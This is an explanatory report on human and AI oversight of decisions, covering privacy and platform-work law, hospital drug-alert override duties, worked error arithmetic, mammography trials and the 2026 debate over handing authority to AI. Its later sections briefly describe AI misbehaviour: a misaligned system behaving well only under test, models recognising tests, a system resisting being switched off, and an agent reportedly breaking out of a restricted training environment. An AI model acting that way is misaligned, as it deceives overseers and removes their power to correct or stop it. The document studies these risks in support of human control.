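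The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them in some circumstances, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A fully automatic dismissal from a job would clearly be significant enough, unlike a beep in a car. A blocked prescription probably affects the patient more than the doctor.

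An employer can't avoid the GDPR rule by having a manager approve every result, because the human involvement must be "meaningful", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. The EDPS observes, though not as a legal interpretation, that a decision is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a system produced it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither law deals adequately with the quality of human oversight.

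The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number in the EU at about 43 million. Platforms must tell these workers about automated monitoring and may not process data on their emotional or psychological state. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.

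EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law implements it, so couriers in most of the EU can't yet use these rights against a platform.

In the United States, workers' rights depend largely on the state. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois employers have had to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses that let software replace human judgement in such decisions to notify workers and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The regulations count a person as involved only if that person can interpret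 the software's output, actually analyses it and has the authority to change the decision.

### Assigning the duties for one alert

These laws leave many details to the employer, and a hospital should settle them before the first alert appears. Suppose a hospital warns prescribers about the combination of warfarin and the antibiotic instead of trying to block it, as the Philadelphia hospitals did. The prescriber is asked for a reason, and the order then goes through. The hospital could assign the duties as follows.

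| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | A committee of doctors and pharmacists, with a named chair | Decide which orders trigger the warning and what it tells the doctor, and record why |
| Keep the alert working | The IT department and the software's maker | Test the alert every week with a fictitious order, and report any change to the rule |
| Override | The prescribing doctor | Proceed at once after giving a short reason |
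| Check each override | The pharmacist on duty | Read the reason the same day, and phone the doctor if it seems unsafe |
| Review the alert | Two clinicians from outside the committee | Every three months, judge samples of overridden alerts, heeded alerts and orders with no alert |
| Hear appeals | A doctor and a pharmacist who had no part in writing the rule | Reply within two weeks, with the power to correct a doctor's record or suspend the rule |

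The pharmacist should have time for this check, since fewer than one patient a day in Philadelphia received both drugs. The bleeding risk usually builds over several days, so a same-day call would normally come in time.

The log should contain the wording of the alert, the version of the rule, the doctor's reason, the pharmacist's response and how often reviewers had recently found the alert to be right. It should also record whether the alert appeared on the screen, which nobody could establish after one of the deaths in Kenya. The hospital should not rank doctors by their number of overrides, because that would encourage them to follow alerts just to protect themselves.

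An override deals with the patient who needs treatment now, while an appeal deals with problems that remain afterwards, such as a bad rule or an unfair mark on a doctor's record. Patients should be able to appeal to the same two people, so the hospital would have to tell them when an alert had affected their treatment.

Suppose a patient bleeds after the doctor prescribes a drug that should have triggered an alert. If the alert appeared and she overrode it for a sensible reason that the pharmacist accepted, the hospital should first ask whether the alert gave them enough information. If she typed only a full stop as her reason, and reviewers had found most of the recent alerts to be right, much of the responsibility is hers. If the alert never appeared and nobody had run the weekly test for two months, the hospital is responsible for that failure, even though the doctor wrote the prescription.

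## Combining human and AI checks

In the hospital plan above, a doctor decides, software checks her decision, and a pharmacist reads her reason for any override. Organisations can also combine human and AI judgement in other ways. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors it catches | Errors it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides and a person checks | AI errors that the person notices | AI errors that the person accepts, and correct AI decisions that the person reverses |
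| A person decides and AI checks | Human errors that the AI flags and the person then corrects | Errors with no flag, right flags that the person ignores, and correct decisions that a false alarm undoes |
| Both decide independently and a third party settles disagreements | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors that both make, and the third party's own mistakes |
| Each case goes to whichever is better at it | Errors that the weaker one would have made | Errors by the one that gets the case, which nobody checks |
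| Either can halt, and going ahead takes both | Wrong approvals that only one of them would have given | Wrong refusals by either |

In a car with partial automation, the AI drives and a person checks. Under Yuyao's strictest rules, a drug goes out only if the doctor orders it and the software approves it. Having a person and an AI decide independently takes the most labour, because the person has to judge every case and somebody else has to settle the disagreements. Sending each case to the better decider saves labour but removes the second check.

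### A worked example

Suppose a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. An AI system then flags 40 of the errors and about 48 (5%) of the 950 correct decisions.

Suppose the person may ignore the AI's flags, and she heeds 70% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. She corrects 28 errors but abandons about five correct decisions, so about 27 errors remain. If the flags are binding, all 40 flagged errors are corrected, but the 48 false flags turn correct decisions into wrong ones. With the ten errors that the AI missed, that leaves about 58 errors, more than the 50 she would make without the AI.

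The result reverses if the AI flags only 0.5% of correct decisions. About 22 errors then remain when the person may ignore the flags, and about 15 when they are binding. If f is the false-flag rate, the two totals are:

Person may ignore flags: 22 + 95f

Flags are binding: 10 + 950f

The totals are equal when f is about 1.4%, and below that rate the binding system leaves fewer errors.

A binding AI flag on a yes-or-no decision has the same result as letting the AI decide alone, because it reverses the person's decision whenever the two disagree. The next table adds two more arrangements. In the first, a second person settles disagreements and is assumed to be right 90% of the time. In the second, either the person or the AI can halt the action, and the results are calculated assuming that half of the cases call for a yes and that errors are equally common in both directions.

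| Errors left in 1,000 decisions | 5% false flags | 0.5% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 | 50 |
| Person may ignore the AI's flags | 27 | 22 |
| AI's flags are binding | 58 | 15 |
| Second person settles disagreements | 19 | 14 |
| Either can halt | 54 | 32 |

Having a second person settle disagreements leaves the fewest errors, but at the higher false-flag rate she has to examine 88 cases. At the lower rate she examines 45 and barely improves on the binding system. If she were right less than about 89% of the time, following the AI would be better.

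Letting either one halt looks poor in the table because it reduces wrong approvals but adds wrong refusals. At the higher false-flag rate, wrong approvals fall from 25 to 5 and wrong refusals rise from 25 to 49. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

The example also assumes that people's behaviour stays the same, but the prospect of review can change which errors they make, as Almog and colleagues found in tennis. The person would probably also trust the flags more if fewer were false. If she heeded 90% of the correct flags at the lower false-flag rate, only about 14 errors would remain, and the binding system would have no advantage.

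### Errors that both make

The AI in this example already tends to err on the same cases as the person. At the higher false-flag rate, it is wrong in 5% of the cases she gets right but in 20% of those she gets wrong. If their errors were unrelated, it would miss only two or three of her 50 errors instead of ten.

Suppose their errors overlapped more, so that the AI flagged only 20 of the 50 errors. With 5% false flags, about 41 errors would remain if she could ignore the flags, 78 if the flags were binding, and 37 if a second person settled disagreements. If either of them could halt an approval, the greater overlap would raise wrong approvals from 5 to 15. Routing cases to the better decider wouldn't help with those that both would get wrong.

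*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI audit layer makes errors largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. This is plausible for slips such as a mistyped dose, but less so for cases everyone finds difficult. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program were run through a million tests and failed together far more often than expected by chance. An AI trained on medical writing may also learn the habits of thought that mislead doctors.

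Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and an AI system are wrong about the same cases before adopting the system. Clinicians and the AI judge each case separately, and reviewers compare their judgments with the correct answer. In a hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 80, the AI alone in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven. The paper suggests a possible threshold of rejecting a system when shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance.

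That threshold seems too strict. They calculate that a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. The AI in their example also fails, although it is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong and could be a valuable check. Their proposed separate limit on shared errors that could cause serious harm is more useful, since a hospital cares most about those.

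A second AI may add little as a check if it makes similar errors to the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters' predictions would reduce the typical error by about 8% at a correlation of 0.77, and by about 32% at 0.2. Combining people and AI can work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and AI models made different errors.

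AI checkers can also be weak at spotting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models checking clinical notes were worse at noticing missing information than false information, and none of five kinds of remedy made them usable for the task. In a study it cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages noticed both kinds of error at similar rates, but they caught only a quarter to a third of each, so a human check alone would not solve the problem.

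### Three ways to combine checks in breast screening

Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram, which makes breast screening a good place to test whole arrangements of human and AI checks. A Swedish trial randomly assigned women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers without it. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women.

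Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. Radiologists also did 44.2% fewer readings (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*), because about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*).

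Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, but the benefit to patients is less certain. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers that radiologists found early, and others may never have done any harm. The trial also tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

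A German breast-screening programme used AI to check radiologists' decisions. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts.

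The AI also labelled more than half of all mammograms as normal, and radiologists still read those, so this was two-way oversight. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women despite the label and found 20 cancers. That is about 13 cancers per 100,000 mammograms labelled normal, compared with 23 in the control group, where radiologists couldn't see the labels. The labels may have made radiologists less careful, but with so few cancers, the difference could also be due to chance.

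After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, with a similar recall rate. However, they chose which mammograms to read with AI, and the adjustment may not have removed all the effects of that choice. Some of the researchers also work for the software's maker.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judged each mammogram independently and other people settled the disagreements. The British study took past mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed arbitration. Final accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but Warren and colleagues estimate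 that total reading time would fall by about 40%.

The arbiters who settled disagreements discarded much of what the AI had added. Of 136 cancers that had appeared between screenings, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4%, but only 8.8% remained flagged after arbitration. Altogether, the arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They had reason to doubt the AI, since it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the location was known. They also spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall. Still, an arbiter with the same training as the first reader may share that reader's blind spots, and would then tend to side with the reader when the AI is right.

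*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone came close to matching the two radiologists, finding 2% fewer cancers (95% confidence interval 7% fewer to 4% more).

### When teams beat the better of the two

A human-AI team that outperforms the person alone may still do worse than the AI alone. In the worked example with 0.5% false flags, the person makes 50 errors, the AI makes 15, and the two together make 22.

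Experiments show the same pattern on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. Human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. According to the summary of these results in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

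Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the same researchers repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) with newer systems. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 results that included AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though these comparisons are exploratory.

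The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because its baseline is whichever of the two scored higher, possibly by luck. Results also vary greatly between tasks. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits.

Routing is one way to divide the work. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge, with help from GPT-4o, whether statements were true.

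| Arrangement | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9% |
| Person with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; otherwise a person decides alone | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; otherwise a person decides with its estimate | 74.9% |

People lowered accuracy when the AI was confident, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They raised it when the AI was unsure, but seeing the AI's estimate in those cases made almost no difference. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mix of people and AI would be negligibly better than the AI alone. The participants were members of the public, so experts might add more.

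Routing also works poorly if people defer to the AI on the cases it finds difficult. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and was not statistically significant.

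One explanation is that people count the same evidence twice. If a doctor and an AI both suspect an infection because of the same lab result, their agreement adds little, but the doctor may treat it as independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate, because it gives the person more evidence to double-count. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that a person who combined the evidence perfectly would always contribute something, but a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person who double-counts.

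Some human-AI teams do outperform both the people and the AI working alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. People alone answered just over a third correctly, and choosing the best AI on the team for each question would have produced about three-quarters. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for court rulings against absent defendants met the legal requirements. The AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, but people with its help generally did even better and caught most of its mistakes. An organisation therefore can't rely on the average result and should test people alone, AI alone and the combination on its own cases.

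### Who checks the AI overseer

Combined human and AI checks that work well at first can deteriorate after an update, which may make the AI more accurate overall but worse at catching the errors that people make. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and recommend repeating the overlap audit after every major update.

Random audits and planted errors reveal different faults. In the worked example with 5% false flags, the AI leaves about 912 decisions unflagged, and ten of them are wrong. If an update made it miss 20 errors instead, reviewers would have to examine about 900 randomly chosen unflagged decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the change, whereas about 40 planted errors would be enough. But planted errors test only for faults that somebody thought of, so an organisation needs random audits too. A second AI could help review the sample, but it may miss the same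 errors as the first, so people should judge at least some of the cases themselves.

Auditors also need a log that doesn't depend on the AI, since the AI's records will omit any case that never reached it. The log should include the person's first answer and the final outcome. Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to require access to the logs and the right to test the system silently as conditions of purchase.

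Staff often notice faults that an audit misses, as when a trading desk asked about a suspicious case for which no alert had appeared. They need a simple way to report such cases to somebody who didn't set the alert thresholds. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits individual decisions while a clinical safety officer looks for drift. Either should be able to pause the system after finding a dangerous fault, or reach a named person who can.

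Pausing the AI is easier when a person makes the decisions and the AI only checks them. The person can carry on without it, though in the worked example her errors would rise from 27 to 50 per 1,000 decisions. If the AI makes the decisions, someone has to be ready to take over, and Wimbledon had no line judges on court when its system was off.

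## Who should have the final say as AI becomes more capable

Letting people overrule or pause an AI system can make results worse if the system is better at the job than they are. In the worked example, making the AI's flags binding left fewer errors when it wrongly flagged less than about 1.4% of correct decisions. As AI improves, more systems will pass such thresholds, and some people conclude that AI should then have the final say.

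### The argument for moving authority to AI

The argument has three steps:

1. The AI makes fewer errors than the person.
2. People's overrides therefore do more harm than good on average.
3. Organisations should therefore limit overrides.

Whether an AI judges better than people depends on the system and the task. In Seoul, reviewers sided with the doctors in 96% of the cases where doctors overrode drug alerts. But in Agarwal's experiment, the AI alone judged statements more accurately than people did.

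A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve on its decisions by overriding it in the right cases, so the AI's greater accuracy doesn't by itself mean it should have the final say. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. If a person reverses half of the wrong decisions and 0.2% of the correct ones, she fixes 50 errors and adds about 20. If she instead reverses 2% of the correct ones, she adds 198 errors, which is more than she fixes. When all errors are equally bad, overrides help if more than half of them are correct.

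Human overrides reduce errors only if they fix more mistakes than they introduce, which gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, someone who reverses half of its errors must reverse fewer than about 0.5% of its correct decisions. If it errs in 0.1% of cases, that limit falls to about 0.05%. People often fail to meet this standard. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

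Even then, an organisation needn't ban all overrides. Agarwal's participants lowered accuracy on high-confidence AI predictions and raised it on low-confidence ones. A hospital could therefore allow overrides when the AI's confidence is low, or when the doctor can point to information the AI didn't have.

### What an average leaves out

An average counts a disaster and a trivial slip as one error each. Suppose one of the AI's 100 errors is a disaster, and the person is as likely to catch it as any other error. If she reverses half of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, her overrides still make the average worse. But they are worthwhile if the disaster would be more than about 300 times as harmful as an ordinary error. That is plausible if an ordinary error means a needless blood test and the disaster is a death.

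Rare disasters are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an AI causes a disaster in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions, a tester would need to observe about 30,000 decisions without a disaster.

The person may also know something the AI doesn't, as some of the Philadelphia doctors did when the software blocked their orders. This advantage will probably shrink as AI systems gain access to more of the record and to what patients and doctors say during a visit. But some of the missing information is about what the patient wants, such as whether they would accept a higher risk of bleeding to avoid a stroke. A hospital can give the AI that preference, but it still has to come from the patient.

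The claim that AI makes fewer errors also depends on people agreeing about what an error is. They agree that a car shouldn't hit the one in front, but not on how to divide a country's income. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources by their own judgment of what to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. No accuracy test could show that an AI divided income better than a parliament, because people disagree about what would make one division better than another.

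### Can people trust the system's aims?

A good record is reassuring only if the system will keep behaving the same way. A misaligned AI system, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, might perform well during testing and badly once it has more power. This is a concern with a general-purpose model that can plan and act by itself, but hardly with an emergency brake, which does one thing.

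Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses this danger in the company's own models. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that they have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, and "somewhat likely" that something would avert catastrophic harm if they did. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

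METR, a group that evaluates AI models, checked this assessment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

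METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but METR says nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed.

METR's finding is a serious problem for the argument for moving authority to AI. That argument applies to AI that is more capable than people, but METR was reassured mainly because the models it considered were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This reassurance weakens as greater accuracy strengthens the case for a handover. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that they had already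 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote in a letter to the prime minister that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). None of this is evidence that today's models have hidden aims, but people who can't rule them out have a reason to keep the power to stop a system, even one that has made very few mistakes.

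### Keeping a veto that costs accuracy

In the worked example with few false flags, letting the person ignore the AI's flags left about seven more errors per 1,000 decisions than making them binding. Anyone who wants to keep a human veto in such a case has to explain why the veto is worth the extra errors.

One argument for giving humans the final say is legitimacy, since people can have a right to decide even when somebody else would decide better. A patient may refuse a treatment that would help her, and voters may elect a government that experts consider incompetent. This argument is weaker when other people bear the harm. A drunk driver, for example, has no comparable right to overrule an automatic brake that would save a pedestrian. The argument also doesn't require humans to have a veto over every decision. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and this is legitimate partly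 because a parliament can change the bank's mandate or take the power back.

Another reason is that many copies of one system can share a fault. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each treat ten patients a year with a rare condition. If their doctors independently choose the wrong treatment in 2% of cases, they mistreat about 200 of the 10,000 patients each year, with little variation. Now suppose one AI system decides for all the hospitals, and there is a 1% chance that it has learned the wrong treatment. The expected number of mistreated patients falls to 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

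If somebody notices the fault after a month and can stop the system everywhere, it mistreats about 830 patients instead of 10,000. Letting doctors override the system helps even if their overrides are often wrong, because hundreds of doctors rejecting the same recommendation is a warning that the system may have a fault. Doctors can share a fault too, if they all learned from the same mistaken textbook, but they don't all change their practice overnight, as copies of one system can after an update.

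The difficulty of regaining authority may matter most. Suppose handing authority to an AI has a 90% chance of producing one unit of benefit a year for 50 years, and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm a year over the same period. If people can reverse a bad handover after one year, the expected result is a gain of 43 units. If they can't, it is a loss of 55, even though the AI is equally reliable in both cases.

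People can lose the ability to reverse a handover even if nobody decides to give it up. Staff retire, nobody trains replacements, and other organisations come to depend on the system. Wimbledon had lost most of its ability to call lines without machines within a year of replacing its line judges. A misaligned system might also try to stop people from switching it off.

The main objection is that a veto gives little protection if nobody can use it well. In the example with one disaster among 100 errors, suppose the person caught only 5% of the AI's errors instead of half. The disaster would then have to be about 3,900 times as harmful as an ordinary error to justify her overrides. Such a veto may even do harm, by making the person a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent, and by giving the organisation an excuse to neglect other safeguards.

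This objection is a good reason not to ask people to approve decisions they have no time or information to judge. It is a weaker reason to give up human authority altogether, because people can exercise that authority when they are able to judge. A doctor who can't assess a recommendation in ten seconds may be able to assess a month's results and pause the system. But if AI eventually makes decisions whose results people can't evaluate either, the objection will also apply to the power to pause it.

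### Braking, prescribing and the off switch

Much of the disagreement about who should have the final say comes from treating very different kinds of power as the same. A car that brakes by itself controls a single action. An AI that chose every patient's drugs would control a class of decisions. An AI that set the rules for prescribing, and decided whether anyone could turn it off, would control how people and AI share power.

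| What the AI controls | How people could test it | How people could recover from a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A single action, such as braking | Compare crashes in cars with and without it | The driver regains control within seconds, and the carmaker fixes the software |
| A class of decisions, such as prescribing | Run randomized trials, though some harms take years to appear | The hospital returns the decisions to doctors, if they still have the skill |
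| The rules and the power to switch the system off | No adequate test, because people disagree about the goal and can't safely repeat the experiment | They would need the system's consent, or would have to force it |

The evidence for letting a system act is strongest for single actions. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without it. Takeover is most clearly justified when a person has no time to respond. The evidence for handing over prescribing is much weaker. In the Kenyan trial, the AI only checked clinical officers' work, and even then the trial could not establish that patients did better. That tool dates from 2025, and a newer model might do better, but it would need to be tested.

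Good results for automatic braking are almost no help in deciding who should control the rules, because they measure how well a system pursues a goal that people chose, not whether it should choose the goal. The results also depend on human control of the rules. Carmakers and regulators could compare cars with and without the system because people decided which cars got it, and they could have withdrawn it if it had caused crashes. If AI controlled the off switch, people would lose the ability to run such a comparison and act on the result.

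By the same reasoning, authority over a class of decisions can move to AI in stages. A hospital could let an AI make final decisions about routine repeat prescriptions for a year, while doctors kept deciding a random tenth of them. This would help doctors keep some of their skill and let the hospital compare their decisions with the AI's. The AI's authority would lapse at the end of the year unless people renewed it.

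### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about these questions in late November. On the 25th, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company.

Supporters of giving AI the final say argue that once it is demonstrably better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. The comparison supports letting AI drive, but not letting it set the speed limit or decide whether a city may ban cars.

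Mills also cited Amodei's remarks in a February *New York Times* interview. Amodei said people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake, but he also expected many cases in which they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

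Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. In his view, Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

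Leaders at two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

The three executives' stated positions on governing society are close. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei.

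The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks are compatible with his distinction, since a safety-critical decision can be a task. His remark about an economy in which AI decides what to reward is harder to reconcile with it, though he offered that only as one possibility.

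The distinction between doing a task and governing is unclear when an AI makes a whole class of decisions. Writing one prescription is a task, but an AI that wrote every prescription in a country would in effect be setting health policy, even if nobody had asked it to govern. The companies have said little publicly about where between these two cases people should keep a veto.

Some people in the AI industry expect humans to hand control to AI, though they don't want this to happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that people share the view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large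 AI lab who didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option and thought it much better than everybody dying. One anonymous conversation can't show how common this view is. The view is also a prediction, which could prove false if companies and governments agreed to limits.

### Proposals to keep the power to stop

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on several limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company also says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of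 a restricted training environment.

The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But it also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity alone can't show.

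Anthropic's plan concerns AI that helps build its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei said the delay could grow. Two weeks gives people some time to look for faults, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest they could easily miss one.

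A company that can stop its own AI keeps only a few humans in control. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants elected governments to shape AI's future and has called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will seek next year as president of the G20, a group of large economies. Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. The public should also be confident that AI does good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

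The AI Security Institute has yet to publish the standards that would give these principles detail. Britain may also lack the means to enforce them at home. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published 12 days before Burnham's call, lists the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in regulation. Without that power, a government that found a dangerous fault in a model might only be able to ask the company to switch it off.
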